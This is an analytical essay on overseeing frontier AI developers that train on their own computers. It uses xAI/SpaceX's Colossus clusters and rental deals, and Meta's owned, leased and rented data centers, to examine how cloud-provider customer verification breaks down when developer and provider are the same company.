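# Meta and xAI: overseeing frontier AI developers that train on their own computers

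## Who supplies the computers, and why verification was placed with cloud providers

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, need at least tens of thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months. Most of these companies rent the chips. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have proposed that governments oversee frontier AI partly through cloud providers, the companies that rent computing capacity to outside customers. Cloud providers would establish who their largest customers are, record how much computing they use, and refuse service to customers who break the rules. This is usually called customer verification or know-your-customer (KYC), a term from banking.

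Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, built very large fleets of chips for their own use. No outside provider could verify them as customers when they trained models on those chips. In 2026, xAI became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now rents capacity to Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI, and Meta was moving toward selling computing to outsiders too, according to the analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis. But a company that rents chips to others still has no outside provider for its own training. This leaves open how oversight that relies on asking providers about their customers would work when the developer and the provider are the same company.

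### Chips, clusters and five roles

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple multiplications and additions at once. Each server holds several chips, and a fast network joins the servers into a computing cluster that can work on a single task. A data center is a building that houses one or more clusters and supplies their power and cooling. A training run is the computation that produces a model. Its size is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs per second.

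The number of operations in a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each, the share of that peak they actually reach, and the length of the run in seconds. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a run of 10^26 operations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order (revoked in January 2025) told developers to report a run, would take around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips 90 days at 34 percent of peak speed. That looks a little high, because at the H100's nominal peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, those numbers multiply out to about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. A rental invoice already lists the type of chip, the number of chips and the hours, so anyone overseeing a run on rented chips only has to estimate the share of peak speed.

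Five separate roles lie between the chip and the finished model. A chip seller, such as Nvidia, supplies the processors. A chip owner, which may be a technology firm or a special-purpose company, holds title to them. A special-purpose company is set up to borrow money and own one asset, which it leases to the user. A data-center operator runs the building. A cloud provider sells access to the machines over a network, a service that US rules call infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The developer decides what to train and runs the code.

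Most frontier AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI that estimates who holds the world's AI chips. OpenAI, for instance, reportedly rents most of its computing on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A separate Epoch AI dataset, announced in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates how much computing is available to five of the top developers. Data-center operators are a further group, distinct from chip owners and users. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Yi, Nie and colleagues (2025) reviewed 775 data-center projects outside the United States and argued that the US government can use operators to regulate chips that have already left the country, which export controls on new sales cannot do.

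One company can also hold nearly all the roles. Google designs chips, owns data centers, rents out capacity through Google Cloud and trains its own Gemini models. For a long time Meta did much the same, except that it didn't rent out capacity. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) uses the label "quasi-hyperscaler" for Meta because its data centers match those of the largest cloud companies, the hyperscalers, in footprint but mainly serve its own applications. In-house training means training on computers that the developer itself controls, whether it owns them or holds them on a long lease. Control matters because a developer that leases a hall full of chips for years and runs them with its own staff may have nobody outside the company measuring what the chips are doing, even though it has a landlord and perhaps a lender.

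### The case for asking the provider

The first detailed proposal responded to a gap in export controls. From October 2022 the United States barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them over the internet, and American cloud providers did not have to identify their customers. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed rules modeled on those for banks, which must identify their clients and report suspicious transactions. They also wanted the scheme to support domestic safety by showing the government who was working on frontier AI and creating a point at which later safety rules could be enforced.

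Egan and Heim's scheme relies on cloud providers' billing records. The government sets a threshold in total operations, at first around the amount used to train the largest models of the day. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can convert each customer's bill into operations and set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer on course to cross it must supply proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and ultimate owners, and a general account of what the computing is for. The provider keeps the records, reports customers who match a government list of high-risk features, and ends access for anyone who reaches the threshold without being checked. It never reads the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less computing than a frontier model needs or clearly enough to train one.

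*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for placing the checkpoint at computing rather than at data or algorithms, which a model also needs. Large clusters are detectable. By the paper's calculation, a 20,000-chip cluster that Amazon had recently announced would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, storage and networking, and Meta and xAI have since built far larger ones. Chips are excludable, because whoever holds them can keep others from using them, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Computing is quantifiable, because anyone with access can count the chips and look up their speed. Finally, a small number of firms control the supply.

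Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A regulator could deal directly with so few companies. But Meta built its fleet for its own use, and Google uses part of its fleet for its own models. Customer verification needs a seller between the chips and the developer, and concentrated ownership does not guarantee that there is one.

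*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues, broadened the idea by proposing that providers secure the models they host, keep records, verify what customers tell regulators, and enforce rules by limiting access. Providers already log the hardware each customer orders and the hours of use, and the paper rates these billing data as very hard or impossible for a customer to falsify. Many also track power draw and network traffic, which differ between training a model and running a finished one. In one academic test, software trained on such data told AI workloads apart with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues caution that the researchers had mostly generated the workloads themselves, on a narrow range of hardware, and that a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a false alarm means reporting a customer to the government. A more serious limit is that a provider cannot currently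 confirm what data a model was trained on, or whether its developer ran a particular safety test, without seeing code or data.

Customers could try to stay below the threshold by splitting a large run among several providers, as money launderers split deposits. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that this would be difficult. Each generation of models has tended to need about ten times as much computing as the last, so if the threshold is set just above what today's models need, a developer would have to divide the next model's run among more than ten providers. Few providers have that much capacity, and splitting a run slows it down. I find this argument persuasive only as long as the tenfold pattern holds and the government keeps moving the threshold.

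A second source of resistance is the objection, cited in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), that verification by cloud providers conflicts with privacy rules. Heim and colleagues had tried to limit this problem by applying the verification duty to only a handful of corporate customers, since European data-protection law mainly protects individuals. This works reasonably well for training runs but much less well for monitoring the everyday use of finished models.

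### Where the argument needs an outside seller

Suppose a law requires developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations, and a developer says it spent the past three months training several small models, each below that threshold. If it rented the chips, the provider has an invoice for 60,000 of them over 90 days, and perhaps network and power readings that look like one continuous job. The provider can compare these records with the developer's statement and flag a mismatch. Heim and colleagues liken this to a selective tax audit, in which the regulator need not watch everyone because someone else keeps separate records.

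A developer that trains in-house probably has data as good as a cloud provider's. It needs to schedule jobs, find broken servers and pay for electricity, so it will log most of what a cloud provider logs. But it has no second party with an opposing interest in the record. A cloud invoice is useful evidence because the seller wants payment for every hour and the buyer will dispute hours it did not use. A company that uses its own computers doesn't need to issue an invoice, and the people who keep its usage logs answer to the same management as the people who file the report.

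The identity check in know-your-customer is trivial when Meta uses its own chips. Knowing that Meta owns them reveals little about what it is training, since SemiAnalysis counts both advertising recommendation systems and frontier models among the main uses for Meta's computing.

The power to cut off service changes most when a developer owns its computers. Egan and Heim saw this power as the great advantage of renting chips over selling them. A seller cannot take back an exported chip, but *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* describes rented computing as something a provider can restrict or shut off at any stage. Sellers also lose this control over chips sold at home. Once Nvidia has delivered a chip, it can decline the next order but cannot easily stop the current run. Excludability, as Sastry and colleagues use the term, is the chip holder's power to keep others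 from using the chips. When the developer is the holder, no outside provider can cut it off, so a government that wants a run stopped must order the developer itself to stop it.

Cloud providers also vary in how independent they are from the developers they supply. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic, and each rents computers to the company it invested in. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both gain from rapid progress. Even so, two companies with separate staff and separate legal exposure would have to agree on the false report.

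### What the proposals say about in-house training

These authors all considered developers with their own computers. Egan and Heim suggested that a broad definition of "compute provider" could include large technology companies that use their chips internally, which would monitor themselves and keep records. They left the details to further research and said the US government would likely need new legal authority over in-house use.

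Heim and colleagues went further, choosing the term "compute provider" over "cloud provider" partly to cover companies such as Meta, which they name. They wrote that a developer should not escape the rules by labeling its usage "internal provisions". But they conceded that verification and enforcement are weaker when a developer is its own compute provider, a problem they compared to that of corporations running their own banks. They suggested addressing it through whistleblower programs, direct inspections by the regulator, and prudential regulation, meaning standing supervision of the kind that banks face.

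Those remedies are fundamentally different from customer verification, which would require Meta to report on itself because it is its own customer. An inspector or a whistleblower can restore some outside check, but the government then has to hire inspectors, protect whistleblowers and obtain the legal power to enter facilities. The cloud scheme was meant to reduce the need for this work by using firms that already kept the relevant records.

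Later work has mostly left the duty of verifying users with cloud providers, where Egan and Heim first put it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still gives Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as examples of who should do it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) acknowledges that a provider's usage data do not cover computers on a developer's own premises. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that governing through intermediaries is necessary but insufficient, though largely for a different reason. If a model's weights (its learned numerical values) are public, anyone can run it without going through one of the few big clouds.

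Two questions remain about Meta and xAI. The first is which powers governments and other outsiders still have over a developer that trains on its own computers, whether through laws that bind it directly or through its dependence on chips, electricity, permits and borrowed money. The second is how many such developers there will be. Inspectors could plausibly cover two companies, but if most frontier training happened in-house, verifying the customers of cloud providers would cover little of it.

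## xAI's Colossus: from private cluster to rented capacity

xAI started out as an ordinary cloud customer. In July 2024 Musk wrote that the company had rented 24,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips from Oracle and had trained Grok 2, the second generation of its AI model, on them. Under a scheme like Egan and Heim's, Oracle would have checked who xAI was and added up its chip-hours. In the same post Musk announced that xAI would build its next system, with 100,000 H100s, itself. The reason he gave was speed, since xAI had started late and needed to build faster than its rivals to catch up. Two years later the company was renting computers to some of those rivals, while still training Grok on machines that no cloud provider supplied.

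### From a factory in Memphis to the stock market

The new system became Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI built the first cluster inside an existing factory shell and had it running in 122 days, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which SpaceX filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. The first cluster at a second site, Colossus II, took 91 days. SpaceX compares these times with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center on a new site. Some of the speed came from gas turbines, whose air permits were disputed. A government that learned of new clusters only through a yearly declaration could easily have found out about either one after it had started training a model.

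xAI did not stop renting altogether. Musk wrote in July 2025 that Colossus had 230,000 chips at work training Grok, while outside cloud providers ran the finished model for users. So xAI had moved training in-house and left with cloud providers the everyday use, for which customer verification works less well.

xAI bought X, Musk's social network, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026. SpaceX's accounts treat both as deals between companies under common control. In June 2026 SpaceX sold shares to the public. It planned to sell about 556 million shares at $135 each, for a total of $75 billion, which would leave Musk with about 82 percent of the votes. SpaceX now has to publish quarterly accounts, and most of what outsiders know about its computing contracts comes from securities filings. But Musk still controls how the company divides its chips between Grok and paying tenants.

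### Who owns the chips

SpaceX leases some of the chips in its clusters from a company tied to Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder, Antonio Gracias, has long sat on SpaceX's board. The Valor company holds title to those chips, and the lease payments come to about $20 billion. SpaceX nevertheless told investors that it owns and operates its clusters, and it listed "full ownership of training infrastructure" among the reasons for Grok's fast development.

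SpaceX's AI business made capital expenditures of $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, on buildings and power equipment as well as chips. These figures are not directly comparable to the $20 billion lease, because lease payments include financing costs and run over several years, but the lease is still significant next to them.

I don't think the lease puts an outside company in the position of a cloud provider. A cloud provider runs the machines and meters their use, whereas a lessor mainly needs to collect rent and have the chips keep their value. If a rule required chip owners to identify their customers, the Valor company would correctly name SpaceX, but this would reveal little about whether SpaceX was training Grok on the chips or renting them to another developer. Training Grok on them is still in-house training, because SpaceX controls the machines.

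### The outside contracts

The first outside customer in SpaceX's filing is Cursor, which makes AI software for programmers. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to supply Cursor with computing, work with it on improving Grok, and take an option to buy the company at a value of $60 billion. SpaceX later signed a merger agreement, and *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists the acquisition among the causes of higher AI revenue in the third quarter. A customer check on Cursor would soon have stopped applying, because the acquisition turned Cursor from a customer into an in-house user.

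Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, came next. On May 6, it announced a deal for all the capacity at Colossus 1, the original site, with more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX reported about 325,000 chips in its June filing. Both figures can be right, because the deal grew between the two dates. Verdict's *anthropic secures spacex deal* cites a post by Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, about an expansion to Colossus II. If Anthropic kept everything at the first site, the expansion added roughly 105,000 chips.

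The fee of $1.25 billion a month applies to the larger number of chips, because the agreements already covered both sites when SpaceX first disclosed the fee on May 20, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026) attributes the whole fee to Colossus 1, which makes each chip look much more expensive than it is. The fee runs through May 2029, with a reduced rate for May and June 2026. The 35 full months from July 2026 come to $43.75 billion, and the two reduced months bring the total close to the "nearly $45 billion" in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

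Those terms are already out of date. At the end of September, Reuters reported from Anthropic's filings for its share offering that the ceiling had risen to $84.5 billion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议* (2026). By late October it was $120.5 billion. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter comparison of the two companies' filings, puts the new fee at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, about two and a half times the June rate. Anthropic expected full delivery in December 2026.

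Under a contract dated June 5, Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips and related equipment, according to Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026). The 33 payments total about $30.4 billion. If SpaceX failed to provide the chips by September 30, Google could, after a one-month grace period, end the contract or reduce its payments in proportion to the number it had received, Virginia Business reported. In late November, Musk said Google wanted more capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Computing Capacity for AI* (2026).

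The smallest of the three deals is with Reflection AI, a US startup that develops openly available models. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*, reports payments of $150 million a month through 2029, for a total of $6.3 billion. That total equals 42 monthly payments, which fits a contract from July 2026 to the end of December 2029. If the contract ended in the middle of 2029, like Google's, the total would be about $5.4 billion.

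| Contract | Monthly fee | Chips | End | Total | Implied price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | $1.25 billion | about 325,000 | May 2029 | nearly $45 billion | $5.27 |
| Anthropic, October terms | about $3.1 billion at full delivery | – | during 2029 | up to $120.5 billion | – |
| Google | $920 million | about 110,000 | June 2029 | about $30 billion | $11.46 |
| Reflection AI | $150 million | – | December 2029, by the total | $6.3 billion | – |

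### What the prices reveal

The last column is the monthly fee divided by the number of chips and by 730, the average number of hours in a month. For Anthropic's June terms, this gives $5.27 per chip-hour. Using 220,000 chips instead would give $7.78, but that would divide the fee for two sites by the number of chips at one.

Google pays more than twice as much per chip as Anthropic did in June, most likely because Google gets newer hardware. According to Musk's July 2025 count, only 30,000 of Colossus 1's 230,000 chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and Anthropic's average price per chip includes that whole site. The two companies' fees also cover processors, memory, storage and networking, possibly in different proportions, and Google may have accepted a higher price.

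This spread in prices limits what an outsider can infer from the fees. At the two prices in the table, Reflection's fee would rent between about 18,000 and 39,000 chips. If the extra $1.85 billion a month in Anthropic's October fee rented chips at Anthropic's June price, Anthropic would have about 800,000 in all. At Google's price, it would have about 550,000. To estimate the amount of training from either number, an outsider would also need to know the type of chip and the share used for training rather than for serving customers.

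SpaceX doesn't have this problem with the hardware, because it knows which chips it assigned to whom and for how long. For Anthropic, Google and Reflection, it now holds the kind of billing records that the cloud proposals rely on. These tenants are also large enough to matter for oversight. Scaling Heim and colleagues' estimate for H100s suggests that a run of 10^26 operations would take about 17 days on Anthropic's 325,000 chips and about 49 days on Google's 110,000, if each tenant could use all of its chips on a single run.

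SpaceX would be an odd choice of verifier, though. It might collude with its customers, but it also competes with Anthropic and Google, which gives it a reason to report them, perhaps too eagerly. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) recounts Musk's public attack on Anthropic's Claude. He also has a great deal of money at stake in keeping Anthropic as a customer.

### How much is left for Grok

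In its June filing, SpaceX put the computing power of the two Colossus sites at about 1.0 gigawatt. By mid-2026 its capacity had reached about 1.4 gigawatts. The company doesn't publish how much of this it uses itself and how much its tenants use, but the contracts allow a rough estimate. Colossus 1 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, based on Anthropic's 300 megawatts and 220,000 chips. At that rate, Anthropic's 325,000 chips and Google's 110,000 would together use about 600 megawatts, and probably more because newer chips draw more power. Under the June contracts, that would have left at most a little over half of the mid-2026 capacity for Grok, X and Reflection's much smaller share.

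The balance since then is unclear. Anthropic's share rose sharply in October, but SpaceX was also building quickly. Gerut reported that SpaceX spent $19.6 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, and IT之家 reported that Musk aimed to have more than a million chips running at Colossus II by the end of the year.

Revenue shows the same shift toward renting. SpaceX's AI business, which includes X, brought in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $2.56 billion in the second, of which $1.6 billion came from new cloud agreements (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In the third quarter the AI business brought in $7.56 billion, more than the Starlink satellite internet business. One unnamed buyer, listed as "Customer B" in SpaceX's accounts, supplied 34.5 percent of the whole company's revenue that quarter, or about $5 billion. Bloomberg has reported that Customer B is Anthropic, and Cape Fear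 Advisors found that the amounts are consistent with that.

Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, goes further and puts rented computing at more than half of SpaceX's revenue. That looks too high for the third quarter, when the whole AI business made up 52 percent of revenue. About $1 billion of the AI business's second-quarter revenue had come from sources other than the new cloud agreements. If those sources held steady, renting out computers brought in at most about 45 percent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. The share could well have passed half since then, as Anthropic's fee rose.

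Musk has pushed Grok's developers to justify their use of chips that others would pay for. Udinmwen reports that Musk sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine, an image and video generator, and warned engineers that they could lose their jobs for wasting chips. This might suggest that in-house training at SpaceX is ending, which would also end the gap in customer verification.

I doubt it. SpaceX told investors in June that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II and had enough capacity for both its own models and its tenants. A frontier training run also needs only a fraction of a fleet this large. If SpaceX had a million chips and rented out 900,000, the remaining 100,000 could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 54 days, even if they were no faster than H100s. In that case, a customer check could cover 90 percent of the company's chips and miss every model it trains.

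### The 90-day clause

In principle, chips that a tenant uses in one quarter could be used to train Grok in the next. SpaceX told investors that the Anthropic agreements let it earn money from the capacity "while still permitting reallocation of that capacity for our own internal initiatives". It can reallocate the capacity because either party can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, a right SpaceX has since described as a usual feature of its cloud contracts.

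The details have changed several times. The May 20 filing described only a 90-day notice period. Musk then called the deal a 180-day lease and wrote that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's". The June 3 version added an initial three months before either side can give notice. Together with the 90-day notice period, that makes about 180 days, which explains Musk's number. Under those terms, either side could leave in early November 2026 at the earliest.

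The October amendments moved that date. According to Cape Fear Advisors, neither side can now start the 90-day cancellation period until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. SpaceX therefore can't use the clause to take back any of Anthropic's capacity before about April 2027, or the rest before the end of May. Google's contract has its own termination right, which can be used after December 31, 2026.

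By June, the Anthropic, Google and Reflection contracts were worth about $81 billion if they all ran to the end. But the cloud agreements that SpaceX signed in the second quarter carried only $14.1 billion in contracted sales, according to SiliconANGLE. The termination right probably explains most of the difference, since a company normally counts only revenue that the customer can't cancel. Anthropic's fees from July to early November 2026 come to about $5 billion, and Google's fees for the six months from October come to $5.5 billion. Google's reduced fees before October and Reflection's payments could account for much of the rest of the $14.1 billion.

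It is unclear whether SpaceX would take the chips back. It told SEC staff in June that if the Anthropic agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or go to its own models. In November, Anthropic executives reportedly told analysts that the deal would not continue past mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite, according to *Musk* (2026), a report on the Serbian news site Naslovi.net. He soon added that Anthropic might want another 10 gigawatts, about seven times SpaceX's entire capacity in mid-2026. The 10-gigawatt figure also appears in IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). I wouldn't put much weight on any of these statements, because they come from two parties to a negotiation.

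The possibility that Anthropic leaves matters more for oversight than how likely it is. If a government relied on customer checks and Anthropic left in the spring of 2027, hundreds of thousands of chips would pass from a tenant with an outside provider to a developer without one. Nobody would have to buy a chip, build a hall or apply for a permit, so the usual signs of a new cluster would be missing. A rule could close this gap by requiring a provider to report when it takes back a large block of capacity for its own use. The provider would still be reporting on itself, but the tenant's last bill would at least show how much capacity it had taken back.

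### Musk's condition on harmful AI

Musk has also said that SpaceX can take back its computers from a customer whose AI harms humanity. At first, this seems similar to the power to cut off customers that Egan and Heim valued in cloud providers.

It is unclear whether any contract contains such a condition. SpaceX's June description of the Anthropic agreements covers the fee, the capacity, the term, the notice period and the ownership of models and data, but doesn't mention harm. That omission isn't conclusive, because SpaceX told SEC staff that it did not have to file the agreements themselves. Cloud contracts commonly let a provider suspend a customer who breaks its usage rules, and the unfiled text could include something similar. Musk may instead have been describing the ordinary right to end a contract for any reason, which would include harm.

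A separate condition would be useful before the first notice dates in 2027, when neither side can use the ordinary right, and in an emergency. If 325,000 chips can complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 17 days, a tenant given 90 days' notice could finish five such runs before losing access. Only a right to suspend service immediately would stop a run already under way.

Even then, someone at SpaceX would have to decide that a tenant's AI was harming humanity. Without access to the tenant's code or data, SpaceX would probably have to rely on public reports or Musk's opinion of the tenant. A tenant that disagreed could go to court, where "harms humanity" would be hard to apply unless the contract defined it.

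Anthropic would take the threat seriously. Once SpaceX delivers all the agreed capacity, Anthropic will pay it about $37 billion a year. According to figures in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic expects its longer-term commitments to other suppliers to cost about $46 billion in the year to September 2027. *Anthropic, Amended* also points out that the SpaceX agreements could end before the replacement capacity arrives. Losing SpaceX's computers would badly slow Anthropic's work, but it wouldn't remove a harmful model, because Anthropic keeps its models and could run them on other suppliers' computers.

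I would be wary of counting a private condition like this as a safety measure. A government can't normally enforce a contract it isn't party to, and the two companies can rewrite the terms without telling anyone in advance, as they did with the price and notice dates between June and October. SpaceX would also have to give up its largest source of revenue to use the condition against Anthropic. The condition covers only tenants, so if Grok were the model doing harm, SpaceX would have no contract to cancel, and the company training Grok would decide whether to stop.

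## Meta's data centers: owned, leased and rented from others

Meta opened its first data center in Prineville, Oregon, in 2011 to run Facebook. When it began to train large AI models, it already had land, networks and staff, so it could train its main models in-house from the start. By late 2026 it relied partly on others. Outside investors own most of the buildings at its largest new site, and several cloud providers rent it chips. A government could question those providers about Meta, though they may know nothing about its largest training runs.

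### From Llama to Muse

In March 2024 Meta described two clusters, each with 24,576 Nvidia H100 chips, that it was using to train Llama 3. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, so anyone could download and run them. The largest, Llama 3.1 405B, came out that July. Training it took 3.8 × 10^25 operations on up to 16,384 chips. At about 40 percent of the H100's nominal peak, that would take 67 days with every chip running. The run used a little over a third of the 10^26 operations that triggered a reporting requirement under the executive order then in force.

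Outsiders could check that total without help from a cloud provider. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying a model's parameters (individual weights) by the tokens (word fragments) in its training data, and then by six. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta reported 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta supplied the token count, but anyone who downloaded the weights could count the parameters.

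The fleet then grew quickly. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, set a target of 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, and later one of more than 1.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025. He gave both figures in social-media posts, and neither is an audited count. In July 2025 he announced two much larger projects. Prometheus, in Ohio, was to start in 2026 at about 1 gigawatt. Hyperion, in Louisiana, could grow to 5 gigawatts over several years, and state regulators have approved new gas plants to supply it. At Colossus 1's rate of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 5 gigawatts would run about 3.6 million chips, or fewer if they were newer chips that draw more power. In January 2026 Zuckerberg put this construction under a new initiative, Meta Compute, with a goal of tens of gigawatts within the decade.

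Meta also stopped publishing its best models. It released Muse Spark in April 2026 but kept the weights private, so outsiders can no longer count the parameters, a check that never depended on cloud providers. Other companies had run Llama on their own computers and on many clouds, but Meta decides where Muse runs.

When Meta (2026) published its third-quarter results, Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder, released a week earlier, "our first frontier model". So Meta now describes itself as a frontier developer, though Llama 3.1 405B had already scored close to the best closed models of its day. Ten million people in the United States and Canada were using Muse when the results came out, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). Serving them also takes chips, so adding chips doesn't necessarily mean that Meta is training larger models.

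### Spending in place of a chip count

SpaceX gives investors a figure in gigawatts for its computing power, but Meta's July results (Meta, 2026) include no count of chips or megawatts. The best public measure of the fleet's growth is therefore capital expenditure, which Meta defines as purchases of property and equipment plus principal payments on finance leases (long leases that accountants treat much like purchases). By that definition, Meta spent $50.9 billion in the first half of 2026. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports third-quarter spending of $34.9 billion.

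Meta has raised its spending forecast for the year several times. In January it expected to spend $115 billion to $135 billion. By October the range was $135 billion to $145 billion, which leaves between $49 billion and $59 billion for the last quarter. Even the lower figure would be about 40 percent more than Meta spent in the third quarter. Analysts had expected about $140 billion for the year, according to a consensus estimate that Gerut cites from Visible Alpha, a financial data service.

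These capital expenditure figures would be hard to convert into a number of AI chips. They include buildings and ordinary servers for Facebook and Instagram, and they leave out the chips that Meta rents, because Meta counts the fees it pays to cloud providers as an operating expense.

### Who owns Hyperion

Meta does not always fully own the sites it designs and runs. In October 2025, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital formed a joint venture to develop Hyperion for about $27 billion. Funds managed by Blue Owl hold 80 percent, and Meta holds 20 percent, a stake also reported in VectorShift's summary of Meta's October 2025 earnings call. Most of the money came from bonds sold by a special-purpose company, and the bond investor Pimco was the largest buyer.

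The venture owns the buildings and the long-lived equipment for power, cooling and network connections. Meta leases all of this back and manages both the construction and the property. The first leases last only four years, though Meta can extend them. Investors would not normally pay for a building this specialized if the tenant could leave so soon, so Meta guaranteed that if it leaves during the first 16 years, it will make up part of any fall in the site's value, up to a cap.

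The Hyperion venture owns the buildings around the chips, not the chips themselves, so it is even less like a cloud provider than the Valor company, which leases chips to SpaceX. Blue Owl could show a regulator the lease and the building plans. An engineer could use these to work out the most power the site can deliver, which would give an upper limit on the number of chips but wouldn't show what they were doing. The short lease also doesn't let the landlord stop a training run, because Meta holds the option to extend it.

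Meta has also formed a venture in Texas with BlackRock, the asset manager. There too, each partner's stake matters less for oversight than who runs the machines. If Meta's staff run them, training there is in-house whether Meta owns 20 percent of the venture or 100 percent.

Meta planned to spread its Prometheus cluster across its own data-center buildings, weatherproof tents and space leased in other companies' data centers. A satellite could photograph the tents. The leased space would be harder to recognize as Meta's, but the landlord would know that Meta was the tenant.

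Leases will soon make up a much larger part of the fleet. At the end of June, Meta had signed about $279 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet*. The book value of all Meta's property and equipment was $225.7 billion on the same date. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since some leases run for up to 30 years and the book value is after depreciation. Even so, they show that an inspector who looked only for buildings that Meta owns would miss much of its future capacity.

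| Date (2026) | Leases not yet begun | Other non-cancelable contracts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 31 | $182.9 billion | $237.7 billion | $420.6 billion |
| June 30 | about $279 billion | $349.3 billion | about $628 billion |
| September 30 | $355.7 billion | $454.5 billion | $810.2 billion |

The total nearly doubled in six months. Most of the rise in leases between June and September came in July, when Meta signed about $68 billion of data-center leases due to begin in 2027 and 2028.

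The September figures come from 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺总额飙升至8250亿美元 主要投向AI算力与基础设施* (2026), a Chinese report on Meta's quarterly filing, which puts the total at about $825 billion. The difference from the table's sum is a conditional promise to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity. Rijo (2026), in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*, describes the $454.5 billion as AI commitments. That label is too broad, because the contracts cover consumer devices such as smart glasses as well as cloud capacity and energy for data centers.

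### What Meta rents

In October 2025 Meta (2025) told investors that it would meet its computing needs "both by building our own infrastructure and contracting with third party cloud providers". It had already started on the second part. The largest contracts with a public size are these:

| Provider | Date | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Google | August 2025 | more than $10 billion over six years, according to press reports |
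| CoreWeave | September 2025 | up to $14.2 billion through 2031 |
| Nebius | November 2025 | about $3 billion over five years |
| Nebius | March 2026 | $12 billion, plus up to $15 billion of unsold capacity |
| CoreWeave | April 2026 | about $21 billion through 2032 |
| Crusoe | June 2026 | about 1.6 gigawatts |

CoreWeave and Nebius are neoclouds, newer providers that mainly rent out AI chips. Oracle also named Meta among the customers behind a jump in its contracted sales in late 2025. The sums in the table come to roughly $60 billion, excluding Crusoe, Oracle and the conditional part of the second Nebius contract. That is about an eighth of Meta's $454.5 billion in non-cancelable contracts, so an outsider who adds up press releases will miss most of what Meta has agreed to buy. Some of the rest is energy and hardware, but the public total doesn't show how much.

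The Crusoe deals are the hardest to classify because Crusoe both builds data centers and runs a cloud service. *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe* (Stan, 2026) reports about 1.6 gigawatts at sites in Texas and Missouri, more than SpaceX's entire capacity in mid-2026. If Crusoe operates the servers for Meta, it will have usage records like CoreWeave's. If it supplies only buildings and power for Meta's own servers, it is a landlord, and a rule for cloud providers would probably not cover the largest deal in the table.

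Under an unusual conditional part of the Nebius contract, Nebius can sell some capacity to other customers first, and Meta has to buy what remains. This is almost certainly the commitment of up to $14.7 billion in Meta's accounts, which 金融界 describes in the same terms without naming the provider. Meta can't know in advance how many of these chips it will get. Nebius will know first, so it is a better source than Meta for that number.

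### What a provider could report about Meta

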